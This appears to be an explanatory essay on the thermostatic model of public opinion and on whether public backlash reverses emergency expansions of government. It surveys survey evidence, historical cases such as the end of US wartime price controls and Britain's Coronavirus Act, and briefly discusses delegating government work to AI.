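# Thermostatic Public Opinion and Backlash as Forces That Reverse Crisis Expansions

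## What would it mean for public opinion to reverse a crisis expansion?

In emergencies, governments take on powers, spending and tools they would not adopt in ordinary times, and afterwards they give some of them up. On 9 November 1946, fifteen months after the end of the Second World War, President Harry Truman ended all wage controls and nearly all price controls that the United States had introduced to hold down wartime inflation. He said that price control had "lost the popular support needed to make it work" (Truman Library, 1946).

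A crisis expansion is a power, programme, expenditure or technology that a government adopts or enlarges because of an emergency. Retrenchment is its withdrawal or reduction by repeal, expiry, court ruling or administrative decision. One explanation for retrenchment is that the public asks for it. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed a general version of this idea, the thermostatic model, in which the public wants less of a policy after the government expands it and more after the government cuts it, other things equal. If the model holds for emergencies, an expansion tends to create demand for its own reduction, and politicians seeking election have a reason to meet it.

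### The thermostat comparison

A household thermostat switches the heating on when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and off when the room reaches it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that the public responds to policy in a similar way. For example, people have a preferred level of defence spending, and when actual spending is below that level, they ask for more. Their demand weakens as spending rises, and if spending passes the preferred level, they ask for less. This is negative feedback, in which a change produces a reaction against it.

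This can work as long as some people want more spending than others, so that the person in the middle of the range can stand for the public. People don't need to have a specific budget figure in mind, an idea that Wlezien thought "would border on the absurd". Surveys usually ask whether the government is spending too much, too little or about the right amount, rather than how much people want it to spend. The answers therefore record a relative preference, the wish for more or less spending than there is now.

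A relative preference can fall because the government has done more or because people want less, and in an emergency both change. A threat raises the amount of protection people want, and the government supplies it. When the threat passes, the public may turn against the budget even though it has not grown further. Similarly, a public that stops supporting rationing when a war ends may be reacting to the peace rather than to the rationing. Wlezien allowed for this by using Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a gauge of how much defence spending they wanted, then looking for the separate effect of spending decisions, which is the only part that is feedback from policy.

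The reaction can also be mild. Stuart Soroka, who developed and tested the model with Wlezien, gave an example in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?*. Going into 1980, Americans wanted much more defence spending. President Reagan increased it substantially, and over the next several years the public's desire for further increases declined. Support for further increases can fall without the public wanting cuts, let alone repeal.

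The thermostat comparison is weakest on the government's side, because voters lack the direct control over a legislature that a thermostat has over heating. American preferences became more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s, and Wlezien reasoned that they would have settled quickly if politicians had followed them closely. So the public may react as the model predicts and still not get the policy it wants.

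### Opinion, backlash, trust and expiry

Thermostatic change can happen quietly, showing up only as a shift of a few points in an annual survey. Backlash is a strong adverse reaction to a policy by the public or by organised groups, and it may or may not follow the thermostatic pattern. SoRelle (2025), in *Countermobilization*, a review of the political scientist Eric Patashnik's book of that name, describes Patashnik's view that a sustained backlash needs motives, means and opportunities. People must believe that a policy takes something from them, have the resources to fight it, and be able to reach officials they can persuade. A small group with all three might defeat a measure that most people still like. Support can also fall across a whole population without anyone organising against the measure. SoRelle suggests reserving the term "backlash" for reactions to a loss of status, which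 would exclude ordinary thermostatic and interest-group politics. That definition would be tidier, but SoRelle grants that one policy can both threaten people's status and impose costs on them, which makes the line hard to draw in practice.

Early in a crisis, people often rally behind whoever is in charge, which political scientists call the rally-around-the-flag effect. Glogger, Shehata and Oleskog Tryggvason (2025), in *The influence of negativity in news coverage on governmental trust*, describe how trust in and approval of governments jumped after the outbreak of COVID-19 and began to decline as the pandemic went on. Zoch and Wamsler (2026), who used a panel of 21,001 people in Germany covering 2017 to 2022, similarly contrast sudden external threats, which raise political trust, with long crises, which damage it. But trust in leaders is different from how much policy people want. Someone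 may distrust the prime minister and still want schools closed. Falling approval is therefore weak evidence that the public wants a measure removed, even if distrust makes people less willing to comply with it.

Some measures end because the law set an end date. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) defines temporary statutes as those with a clause that terminates legal authority on a specified future date. This is called a sunset clause. Britain's Coronavirus Act, which became law on 25 March 2020, set a two-year limit on its temporary powers. According to the UK government's *14th Coronavirus Act report* (2022), 20 of the provisions expired early and most of the others ended on the planned date, 24 March 2022, but the government extended five. The schedule came out of a political bargain. Some MPs had not wanted to grant the powers for the full two years, so the government offered a renewal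 process every six months, according to the Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Act renewal*. The House of Commons voted to keep the powers in September 2020 and again in March 2021.

### Attributing a reversal to opinion

A measure's disappearance therefore doesn't show that the public removed it. The emergency may have ended, the sunset date may have arrived, a court may have struck the measure down, or it may have stopped working. A measure can even lapse while the people who write to the government about it support it. In the summer of 1946, months before Truman's November statement, the price control law expired after he vetoed a weakened replacement. Truman asked the public by radio to press Congress to prevent inflation, and Time magazine reported that the resulting telegrams ran 50 to 1 in favour of his action. The White House did the counting, and people who send telegrams are not a random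 sample, but it is still hard to describe that lapse as the public getting its way.

To credit opinion with a reversal, one would want evidence of three things:

1. Opinion moved first. Surveys that repeat the same question should show the public turning against the measure before officials decided to withdraw it. A shift that comes afterwards may only mean that people followed their leaders.
2. Decision-makers responded to it. Cabinet papers, votes or private letters should show officials acting because of what the public wanted, and not because of a court order or a shortage of money.
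3. The measure would otherwise have continued. It had no expiry date close at hand, the emergency had not plainly ended, and similar governments whose publics were calmer kept similar measures in place.

Truman's decision in November 1946 meets these requirements only in part. He said that price control had lost popular support, but in the same statement he also blamed an unworkable law from Congress and sellers who were withholding goods. The election of 5 November had just given the Republicans control of Congress. The notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, November 8, 1946* (1946) record that Truman wanted the step taken "carefully" and not on the basis of the election results. He may have been describing his motive honestly or worrying about how the decision would look. John Snyder, the treasury secretary, told the meeting that people expected Congress to throw out the controls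 anyway. A New Zealand editorial writer, in The Press' *Decontrol in U.S.A* (1946), thought the decision might well have been the same if the election had gone the other way, because price control had been decaying from the end of the war or even earlier. Public opinion probably contributed to the decision, perhaps mostly through the Congress that had weakened the law, but it is much harder to show that the controls would have survived if the public had still supported them.

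This test is strict because it requires a visible shift in opinion first, so it will miss the influence of opinion that officials only anticipate. Politicians who expect opposition may drop a measure before any survey detects it, and MPs won six-monthly votes on the Coronavirus Act before the Act took effect.

### Kinds of reversal

A full reversal returns the government to roughly where it stood before the crisis. Truman's order on wages came close to this. It ended every wage and salary control under the Stabilization Act of 1942 and left in place only separate rules for plants that the government was operating. His decision on prices was a partial reversal because it kept controls on rents, sugar and rice. Truman argued that housing was desperately short and that tenants were in no position to resist extortionate demands.

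A government can also give up a tool in one place and keep it in another, so counting only the offices it closes can make a partial reversal look complete. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness, a programme to search very large collections of public and private records for signs of terrorist plots. It caused an uproar over privacy, and in September 2003 Congress ended its funding and closed the office that ran it. Within days, Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) pointed out that the legislators' report on the bill left intelligence agencies free to use similar tools against foreign terrorism. Five months later, Sniffen (2004), in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*, found that some of the projects had moved to intelligence offices and that Congress had not touched a separate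 $64 million research programme of a similar kind. Steve Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said that it all looked "like a shell game". That is a little too harsh, since Congress did for the time being forbid the use of the transferred software against Americans on US soil.

Sometimes a reversal leaves the government with less power than it had before the emergency. American states moved in this direction after the first year of the pandemic. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023) covers 1,531 bills on emergency health authority that state legislators introduced between January 2021 and May 2022. Of these, 191 became law, in 43 states and the District of Columbia. Sixty-five of the laws contracted emergency authority and 17 expanded it, while 163 regulated the use of particular measures and 30 stopped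 local governments from using measures such as mask mandates (one law could do several of these things). These counts do not measure how much authority governments lost, and some of the laws may have removed only what the pandemic had added. Others limited powers that officials would need in the next outbreak.

The thermostatic model does not by itself predict which of these outcomes will follow. The signal stops when policy reaches the level people prefer, whatever that level is. If a crisis leaves people wanting more government than before, a partial reversal will satisfy them. If it turns them against a power they had never thought about, they may not be content until the government has less of that power than it had before the crisis.

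### The ratchet

The rival expectation is the ratchet, the claim that government shrinks after a crisis but stays larger than it was before. Robert Higgs, the economist who popularized the argument, writes in an Econlib entry that governments reversed much of their wartime growth but not all, so each episode left them permanently larger. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

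Higgs gives two main reasons. Wartime powers were written into statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, and the experience of activist government persuaded many former opponents that the state should do more. Research on policy feedback, or how policies change later politics, adds that new programmes create constituencies that defend them. Brown University's *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (2022) summarises an essay in which Patashnik cautions that scholars formed this view when American politics was far less polarised.

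The ratchet and thermostat models conflict when people want a smaller government but it stays large anyway. They are compatible when the public has come to believe in a larger state, because its preferred level of government has risen and even a thermostatic public would not push to reverse the expansion.

### AI delegation and the question of timing

AI delegation means giving an AI system, with or without human review, tasks or decisions that people previously handled. A government might do this in an emergency because it has too few staff or too little time. England made an early decision of a similar kind in August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped school examinations, though it used a statistical formula and not AI in today's sense. The exam regulator, Ofqual, published calculated A level grades on 13 August, and Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students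 get teacher-assessed grades* reported that the process had lowered about 39 per cent of teacher-assessed grades. On 17 August ministers gave way and let students receive the teacher-assessed grades, and the UK government acknowledged in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* that there had been too many inconsistent and unfair results.

The reversal lag, the time from a measure's adoption to its effective withdrawal, was very short in this case, partly because an alternative was ready. *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* announced that students would receive grades based on what their teachers had already submitted. Schools had kept their fallback capacity: the staff, skills, records and procedures needed to do a task again without the system that replaced them.

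Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state by handing work and decisions to AI in many small steps, without any sudden seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observe that these systems serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought to run. If AI takes over that labour and thought, they argue, both kinds of influence weaken, and the loss could become "effectively irreversible". If they are right, delegation to AI would erode the power of the vote, through which a thermostatic public exerts its influence.

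Wartime price controls were corrected slowly, but the country still had buyers and sellers who could set prices themselves. Timing may matter more when work is delegated to AI, because people might lose the ability to take it back. It is unclear whether the public would turn against the delegation, and whether governments would act on that reaction, in time.

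## How does the thermostatic model work, and what is the evidence for it?

The thermostatic model rests on a subtraction. The public's relative preference for a policy (R) equals the level it prefers (P*) minus the level it has (P):

R = P* − P

Suppose people want the government to spend $120 billion a year on defence, and it spends $100 billion. The gap, R, is $20 billion, so they ask for more. If spending rises to $115 billion, R falls to $5 billion. But if a foreign threat raises the preferred level to $135 billion in the same year, R is still $20 billion after the increase. A government can therefore expand a good deal during an emergency without any reaction showing in the polls.

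### What the surveys measure

The usual survey question, whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount, measures R. The General Social Survey (GSS) has asked Americans this question about defence, health and other areas since 1973. Someone who answers "too little" is comparing what they want with what they think the government spends now, so the answer already has P subtracted from it.

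A few survey questions do measure P*. Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, give the example of abortion, where the GSS asks whether a woman should be able to obtain a legal abortion in each of six circumstances. The answers describe the law people want, regardless of the current law. Very few policies can be measured with questions like these.

Wlezien turned the GSS answers into one number, net support, by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little". If 45 per cent say too little and 20 per cent say too much, net support is +25. The measure is rough because it does not register changes of feeling among those who chose "about the right amount", who were between a quarter and a half of respondents, depending on the year and the subject.

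Subtracting last year's version of the equation from this year's gives the form that Wlezien tested, in which Δ means the change since the year before:

ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

Wlezien used changes because he expected opinion to stay where it was until something moved it. In theory, a one-unit rise in policy should lower R by one unit. But R is measured in percentage points, P is measured in dollars, and P* is not observed, so researchers can only test whether the signs are right. Net support should fall when spending rises and the preferred level does not.

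That condition matters because without a separate measure of P*, a researcher could blame any contrary result on an unseen change in what people wanted, and no evidence could count against the model.

### The American test

Wlezien compared net support with the spending Congress authorised (appropriations) from 1977 to 1991 for defence and five social programmes: big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. He measured appropriations as a percentage change after inflation.

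Wlezien used net dislike of the Soviet Union to gauge how much defence spending Americans preferred. He took polls that asked them to rate "Russia" on a ten-point scale from −5 to 5, and subtracted the percentage who liked it from the percentage who disliked it. To gauge preferred spending on social programmes, he used a University of Michigan question about whether the next five years would bring good times or widespread unemployment and depression. Earlier research had found that Americans became more liberal as they grew more optimistic about the economy.

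The defence equation came out as follows:

Change in net support = 11.53 + 0.66 × (this year's change in net dislike) + 0.60 × (last year's change in net dislike) − 2.70 × (percentage change in appropriations)

Each 1 per cent real rise in appropriations cut net support for more defence spending by 2.70 points, other things equal. The standard error is 0.41, so anything from about 1.8 to 3.6 points is plausible. Each extra point of dislike raised net support by 0.66 points in the same year and 0.60 in the next. The equation accounts for 84 per cent of the variation in the yearly changes, but there were only 15 of them.

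The constant, 11.53, is the number of points by which net support would rise each year if appropriations and dislike both stayed the same. Dividing it by 2.70 gives the growth in appropriations that would hold opinion steady, about 4.3 per cent a year. The public's preferred level of defence spending was therefore rising at about that rate, and a budget that grew more slowly left people wanting more. Wlezien suspected that rising incomes were the reason but did not test the idea. The constant also includes the effect of anything else that steadily pushed support upwards in those years, so the figure may not apply to any other period.

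Opinion reacted quickly. Wlezien found that people responded to appropriations rather than to agencies' actual spending, and that a poll taken each December already showed most of the response that the GSS measured the following spring.

Reverse causation, from opinion to budgets, probably doesn't explain this result. If Congress gave people what they asked for, high support would go with high spending and the coefficient would be positive, so any such effect would have hidden some of the negative feedback. A 1992 study of American defence opinion by Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett was harder to reconcile with the result, because it found no feedback at all. Wlezien answered that they had averaged all the polls in a calendar year, mixing answers from before and after the budget decision, and had not looked at the response to the coming year's appropriations. That criticism is fair, given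 how fast opinion moved.

The result could also depend too heavily on one episode. Appropriations rose fastest in 1981 and 1982, around the start of the Reagan build-up, and support for further increases collapsed. If people had become less alarmed for some reason that dislike of the Soviet Union doesn't capture, the equation would wrongly attribute the collapse to spending. Without those two years the estimate falls from 2.70 to 2.46, and with 1974 to 1976 added it is 2.26. In a companion study, *Dynamics of Representation* (1996), Wlezien used only regular appropriations and got 1.90, or 1.57 after allowing for 1982 separately. The effect is negative and statistically reliable in every case, but the largest estimate is nearly twice the smallest.

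The public responded much less to social spending. Appropriations for a programme did not reliably affect support for it, except for welfare, where a 1 per cent rise cut net support by 0.14 points. When Wlezien used total social appropriations instead, a 1 per cent rise lowered net support across the five programmes by 0.18 points, so a 10 per cent rise would lower it by less than two points. His explanation was that people hear that a president has cut "social programmes" without learning which ones. Consistent with this, better-educated people responded more to social appropriations, while the response to defence appropriations was much the same at every level of education.

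Support for defence spending can also affect support for social spending. For every point that fear of the Soviet Union added to support for defence spending, support for social spending fell by about a tenth of a point. There was no effect in the other direction. An emergency can therefore slightly reduce support for unrelated programmes, even when those programmes have not grown.

### A crisis, worked through the defence equation

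The table applies the published coefficients to a hypothetical short emergency. In year 1 a threat appears, net dislike of the foreign power rises by 20 points, and the government raises defence appropriations by 10 per cent. In year 2 the threat passes and net dislike falls back by 20 points. In years 2 and 3 the government keeps the larger budget and lets it grow at the break-even rate of about 4.3 per cent a year. The last column shows how net support would change under the same budgets without the threat. The example illustrates how the equation works and is not a forecast.

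| Year | Growth in appropriations | Change in net dislike | Change in net support | Change with no threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | +20 | −2.3 | −15.5 |
| 2 | 4.3% | −20 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.3% | 0 | −12.0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | −15.5 | −15.5 |

In year 1, the extra spending lowers net support by 27 points, but the constant adds 11.5 and the rise in dislike adds 13.2, so net support falls by only 2.3. In year 2, the fall in dislike subtracts 13.2 points and the delayed effect of the earlier rise adds 12, for a net loss of 1.2. In year 3, the delayed effect of the fall in dislike lowers net support by 12 points, with nothing to offset it.

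The threat delays the reaction but doesn't change its total size, because the threat's rise and fall cancel out. Most of the reaction comes in a year when neither the budget nor the threat changes unusually. At the end of year 2, the budget would be nearly 15 per cent larger than before the crisis and net support would be down 3.5 points. An official might well conclude from the polls that the public had accepted the new level, since the equation's typical error in a single year is about 7 points and so small a drop would be impossible to tell from noise.

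The length of the delay depends mainly on the threat. If dislike had stayed 20 points higher, net support would have been about 10 points higher at the end of the three years than at the start, despite the larger budget. The reaction would not have come until relations improved.

A fall of 15.5 points does not mean that the public wants the old budget back. The preferred level of spending has been rising all along, so the government could reverse the fall with a single real cut of about 1.5 per cent, or a freeze lasting a little over a year, and keep most of the crisis increase. The coefficients in *Dynamics of Representation* imply a smaller fall of about 12 points for the same 10 per cent increase.

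### Britain, Canada and other countries

Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, tested the model in the United States, Britain and Canada, where pollsters had asked nearly the same question about spending. They expected the British public to respond most to changes in spending, because in a federal country several governments spend money on the same things, which makes it hard for voters to tell whether the total has gone up or down.

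The results broadly followed that order. In Britain, where the defence budget averaged about £17 billion in 1987 prices, an extra £1 billion of defence spending lowered net support by 15 points. That is roughly 2.5 points for each 1 per cent increase in spending, close to Wlezien's original American estimate. The British also reacted to health and education spending separately, as well as to the general trend in domestic spending.

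In the United States, the response to spending was negative in all six areas that Soroka and Wlezien examined, but for defence it looked much smaller than before. A rise of $10 billion, or 3.3 per cent, lowered net support by 2.1 points, whereas the 1995 equation would give almost 9. The two figures aren't directly comparable. The later one uses money spent rather than appropriated, and it comes from a model in which part of each year's opinion carries over to the next, so the effect of a lasting increase builds up over time. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to treat 2.70 as a constant.

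Canadian opinion was much less consistent. The estimate for defence was positive in one version and negative in another, and among the domestic programmes, opinion responded clearly to a programme's own spending only for welfare and the environment. Canadians did react to the general trend in social spending, including in health and education, where the analysis had found no reliable response to each programme's own budget.

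Wlezien and Soroka extended the evidence beyond three countries with an international survey that asked people in 17 countries, in up to four waves between 1985 and 2006, whether they favoured cuts in government spending. They scored the answers from −100 (everyone strongly favours cuts) to +100 (everyone strongly opposes them). When government spending rose by 1 per cent of GDP, the score fell by about 0.75 points, after allowing for unemployment and for how much responsibility people thought the government should have. The fall was about 2.3 points in countries with little federalism and close to zero in highly federal ones.

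This evidence is weaker than the number of countries suggests. It comes from 38 observations, or 31 for the comparison of federal and unitary countries, and most of the variation is between countries rather than over time. A simple comparison of changes between 1996 and 2006 gave a correlation of −0.35, which could easily be due to chance. Wlezien and Soroka accept that their estimate probably overstates the effect of federalism, because it implies almost no reaction in the United States and Canada, where their year-by-year studies found a reaction.

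### The American evidence thirty years later

In *What moves (spending) mood?*, Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) used American data from 1976 to 2019 to study why support for spending on education, the environment, health and welfare tends to rise and fall together. People might react to each budget separately, with the budgets happening to move together, or they might react to social spending as a whole.

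The evidence suggests that the public responds mainly to total social spending rather than to spending in each area. An extra $100 billion of total social spending, in 2012 prices, lowered net support in the four areas by about 2.4 points in the same year. Spending in the particular area made no significant difference beyond that, although there were hints of a separate response to welfare spending. Education was an exception, since support for it did not respond reliably to either total social spending or education spending. These results confirm the pattern Wlezien found in 1995 and draw on nearly three times as many years of data as he had.

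The president's party also mattered, unlike in the 1995 study. Net support for social spending was about 3 points lower under Democratic presidents than under Republicans, even at the same level of spending. People may assume that Democrats are spending more, or they may be reacting to laws and orders that don't show up in the budget. Allowing for the president's party reduced the effect of $100 billion only from 2.4 points to 2.1, so party accounts for little of the response to spending.

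The larger revision concerns P*, the public's preferred level of spending. Van Hauwaert and colleagues used real GDP as a proxy for it and found that the preferred level of social spending rose considerably as the country grew richer. The effect of GDP was at least as large as that of spending. This helps explain a puzzle that Wlezien and Soroka (2019) examined in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending*. Welfare spending in the United States had grown over the decades, while support for further increases stayed roughly level. If people react against each increase, something else must have been raising support, and most of that upward pressure turned out to be economic.

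The public may react against a sudden crisis expansion, as the model predicts, but a few years of economic growth may then raise the public's preferred level enough that people are content with the expansion. A government that waits could keep a good part of what it added.

### A preferred level that nobody observes

All these results depend on finding a stand-in for P*. Researchers have used many: consumer confidence, unemployment, GDP, income inequality, and the "misery index" (the inflation rate plus the unemployment rate). The choice can matter a lot. Using the misery index, Soroka and Wlezien found that hard times made the British want more spending on education and made Canadians want less on health and the environment. The two publics may react to hard times in opposite ways, or the index may be a poor guide to what either of them wanted.

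The 2025 study by Van Hauwaert and colleagues contains a sharper example. When they left GDP out of one of their models, the effect of spending changed sign, so that higher spending appeared to go with slightly more support for further increases. They say the theory predicts this, since R depends on both P* and P and it makes no sense to estimate one without the other. That is correct, but GDP and social spending rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.95, so the negative feedback shows up only in the years when they diverged. Adding a simple time trend to a similar model hardly changed the effect of spending, which suggests that the effect isn't just a product of both GDP and spending rising over time.

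The problem is worse for emergency measures. Researchers studying defence spending could use polls that had already been asking Americans for years how they felt about Russia. No comparable series measures how much surveillance or how many restrictions on movement people want, separate from how much they have. Without one, it is hard to distinguish a reaction to the measure from relief that the danger has passed.

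The samples are all small. Wlezien had 15 annual observations for defence. The social spending analysis had 75, but these covered five programmes over the same 15 years, so total social appropriations took only 15 different values. The series for Britain and Canada covered at most 18 years. Soroka and Wlezien filled gaps in the polling by drawing a straight line between the years on either side, which they say made the estimates look more reliable. With so few years, one unusual episode can shift a coefficient substantially. The direction of the effect is more reliable than any estimate of its size, because it has been the same in several countries and with different measures of spending and stand-ins for P*.

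Research on the model also long left out how the public learns about changes in spending. Neuner and colleagues quote a reviewer of Soroka and Wlezien's 2010 book, also called *Degrees of Democracy*, who objected that it assumed people learn that policy has changed but did not examine the media messages through which they would learn this. Soroka and Wlezien added news coverage to the analysis in *Information and Democracy* (2022). They again found that the public reacts against spending, and that news coverage is a critical link between the two. The reaction to a crisis measure therefore depends partly on whether journalists are still covering it once the crisis is over.

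Almost all of this evidence comes from ordinary budgets, and researchers have often removed emergencies from the data or adjusted for them. Soroka and Wlezien adjusted their American defence estimates for the 1991 war with Iraq, and their Canadian ones for the period after the attacks of September 2001, when support for defence spending jumped. Van Hauwaert and colleagues used data only up to 2019 so that the extraordinary spending of the pandemic would not distort their results. These choices are sensible for studying normal politics, but they mean that the model has been tested best in years when governments changed their budgets by a few per cent. Applying it to a sudden, very large expansion involves a good deal of extrapolation.

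## When does the public fail to react, or come to accept the change?

Americans reacted quickly to changes in defence spending but hardly at all to changes in education spending, although the thermostatic model uses the same equation, R = P* − P, for both. People react only if they notice that policy (P) has changed and the level they prefer (P*) doesn't change with it. A crisis expansion may therefore provoke no reaction if it is too obscure or technical for most people to follow, or if the emergency leaves them wanting more government than before.

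### Learning that policy has changed

Soroka and Wlezien measured what people could have learned about spending from news coverage since 1980 in 17 newspapers and on six television stations. They picked out sentences that described spending as rising or falling in one of five areas, then subtracted the number of "down" sentences from the number of "up" sentences for each budget year. They told Grossmann that this signal tracked actual spending on defence, welfare and health, and that public preferences responded to it. This pattern did not hold for education or the environment, and every outlet did a poor job of conveying which way environmental spending was going.

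The reaction was also slower than Soroka and Wlezien had expected. People seem to adjust to signals that accumulate over several years, not only to the latest year's news. But the study covers only budgets. A surveillance power or new computer system has no single figure that goes up or down each year, and the government may keep the details secret.

### Salience and the "most important problem"

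Salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue. Researchers often measure it by counting the people who name an issue as the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that this measure mixes how much people care about an issue with how dissatisfied they are. Someone who cares a great deal about national security may never mention it because they think the country is safe. Mentions of one issue also depend on other issues. When the economy weakened, fewer Americans named defence, though they may have cared about it just as much as before.

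Wlezien used American data from 1973 to 2000 to test how much this matters. Two measures of how things were going, an index of leading economic indicators and the public's net dislike of Russia, explained about 73 per cent of the variation in economic mentions and just under 60 per cent of the variation in foreign affairs mentions. Changes in how much people cared about foreign affairs could account for at most the remaining 40 per cent.

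Wlezien then tested whether people responded more strongly to defence appropriations in years when more of them called defence the most important problem. The estimated difference was zero, but the data covered only 22 years and an issue that mattered to the public throughout. An emergency can therefore drop off the list of top problems without people losing interest in what the government does about it. We can't infer from this result how people respond to measures that never had their attention.

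### Inferring policy from the party in power

Following even a well-covered budget takes more attention than most voters give to politics. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) found it a little strange that the thermostatic model works as well as it does, and proposed a simpler explanation, which they call the implied thermostatic model. In this model, voters need to know only the president's party and that Democrats generally do and spend more than Republicans, except on defence, where the reverse is true. When a Democrat is in the White House, voters infer that policy is moving to the left and start asking for less.

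Their example is President Obama's health reform, the Affordable Care Act. Its central requirement, that people buy insurance, came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the law resembled the Republican Mitt Romney's plan in Massachusetts. The public still saw it as decisively liberal, because a Democratic president championed it and nearly all the votes for it came from Democrats.

*Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier paper by Coggins, Stimson and the same two colleagues, shows how opinion can swing without anyone changing their mind. Suppose preferences run from 0 (the most government) to 100 (the least), and Democrats govern at 30 and Republicans at 70. A third of voters are below 30, a third are between the parties, and a third are above 70. Under a Democratic president, only the first group wants the government to do more, so support for more government is 33 per cent. Under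 a Republican, the middle group also wants more, because policy is now to the right of its unchanged preferences, and support rises to 67 per cent.

The researchers sorted issues into three classes and tested the idea on surveys through about 2010. For each issue, they averaged the yearly changes in opinion, reversing the sign under Republican presidents so a negative average meant movement away from the president's party.

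| Class of issue | Examples | Series tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan: the parties regularly disagree | Taxation, health, defence | 21 | 20 moved away from the president's party, about half of them reliably |
| Non-partisan, or partisan only at times | Education, Social Security, crime, space | 10 | 4 moved away, none reliably |
| Cultural shift | Equal rights for black people, women and gay people | 3 | No reliable response to the president's party; a steady trend towards equality |

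On average, opinion moved away from the president's party by 2.4 points a year on defence, 0.7 on taxation, 0.5 on health and less than 0.1 on Social Security, the public pension programme.

It seems right that the thermostat fails on non-partisan issues because voters can't tell from a change of president which way policy will go, but the test cannot distinguish this from a simpler explanation. If both parties make much the same decisions about space or public lands, policy barely changes when they alternate, and Wlezien's original model would also predict no reaction. Coggins and colleagues also sorted the issues by their own judgement, and they say the results are best viewed as illustrations of a pattern. The 20 out of 21 result is weaker than it looks because some of the issues overlap, such as health and health reform, or the size and the role of government.

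Parties often support crisis expansions together, at least at first, which gives voters no party cue. On this theory, the public would react weakly until the parties took opposing sides. The reaction might also fade when the presidency changed hands, even if the new president kept the measure, because voters would assume that policy was now moving the other way.

To react, voters also need to know who is responsible. Atkinson and colleagues expect a weaker reaction when different parties control the White House and Congress, though they did not test this. Wlezien and Soroka's finding that the public reacts less in federal countries is consistent with that expectation. In an emergency, national, regional and local governments often act at once, and people may struggle to tell whose rules they are following.

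### Do people respond to policy as well as party?

Party inference cannot be the whole explanation. Soroka and Wlezien found that spending and news coverage each affected preferences even after controlling for the president's party, and Van Hauwaert and colleagues found that party accounted for little of the response to social spending.

Before President George W. Bush cut taxes in the early 2000s, many Americans thought their taxes were too high. Fewer thought so afterward. Soroka told Grossmann that the belief fell most among the rich and, to a lesser extent, the middle class, who gained the most from the cuts. If people had reacted only to having a Republican president, there would be no obvious reason for those groups' views to change the most.

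Wlezien also described the thermostatic response to spending changes as virtually identical among supporters of different parties, although Republicans, and to some extent independents, seemed to respond more to other information in the news. People guided only by party loyalty would be unlikely to turn against more spending when their own party was providing it.

The two explanations are compatible. The president's party is an easy and usually accurate guide to the direction of policy, and news can correct or refine what people infer from it. Atkinson and colleagues can cite earlier research that found thermostatic movement when governments were not acting at all, which is hard to explain if people respond only to policy. News coverage of an emergency measure probably matters more when the measure is large and concrete, while the president's party probably matters more when the measure is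 one of many that people cannot follow.

### When the preferred level moves

On the cultural-shift issues, by contrast, support for equal rights rose by roughly four to seven points a decade, whichever party held the presidency. People changed their minds, and younger generations with more liberal views replaced older ones. In the model's terms, P* rose steadily, and its rise outweighed any reaction to changes in policy.

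Coggins and colleagues think a war or a depression could have a similar effect. They argue that if an event changes what people want from government, the change tends to be permanent, and a new party in power will not reverse it. They did not test this for emergencies, but it is one way the ratchet could work.

### Early backlash, later acceptance

People might also object to a change at first and then get used to it. Ura (2014), in *Backlash and Legitimation*, found this pattern in public responses to US Supreme Court decisions. The thermostatic model predicts that a liberal ruling makes the public more conservative. Legitimation theory, which goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, predicts the opposite, because the Court's association with the Constitution gives its decisions authority.

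Ura used data from 1956 to 2009. To measure opinion, Ura used the "public mood" index, which combines dozens of series of survey answers to show how liberal Americans' policy preferences are. For each year, Ura counted the liberal rulings that reached the front page of the New York Times, subtracted the conservative ones, and added the result to a running total. Ura also controlled for major laws, inflation and unemployment.

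Each additional liberal ruling moved the public mood 0.09 points in a conservative direction in the same year. About 28 per cent of the remaining gap between that position and the long-run one then closed each year, and in the long run the mood ended up 0.09 points more liberal than before the ruling. The estimates imply this path, where k is the number of years since the decision:

Effect on mood = 0.09 − 0.18 × 0.72^k

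| Years after the ruling | Effect on mood (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 |
| 1 | −0.04 |
| 2 | about 0 |
| 3 | +0.02 |
| 5 | +0.06 |
| 10 | +0.08 |

These effects were tiny for a single ruling, but a typical year brought a net change of about five rulings, enough to move the mood by nearly half a point. Rulings that did not make the front page had no reliable effect in either direction.

Older polling evidence suggests a similar timetable. Ura re-examined Thomas Marshall's 1989 study of 18 pairs of polls taken before and after Court decisions. Marshall's estimates imply an initial shift of 7.4 points against the Court's position that shrinks by 2.2 points a year, so opinion would move to the Court's side after a little more than three years. Comparing polls taken shortly before and after a decision would miss that later movement.

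People do not get used to every policy in this way. In the same analysis, each major liberal law moved the mood 0.26 points in a conservative direction in the long run, with no sign of later acceptance. Most crisis expansions come from legislatures and governments, so the lasting reaction to laws is probably the better guide to them. A court ruling upholding an emergency power might help people accept it, but that is speculation.

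Even when the Court makes the change, some people may not come to accept it. *The Costs of Policy Legitimation*, a later test of the theory, found that when people learned the Court had upheld an affirmative action policy, support for the policy rose only among Democrats, while Republicans came to think less of the Court. Ura's national averages cannot show such a split. His model also leaves out slow social changes, such as growing support for equal rights, that might have influenced both the Court and the public.

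### Looking for a backlash and not finding one

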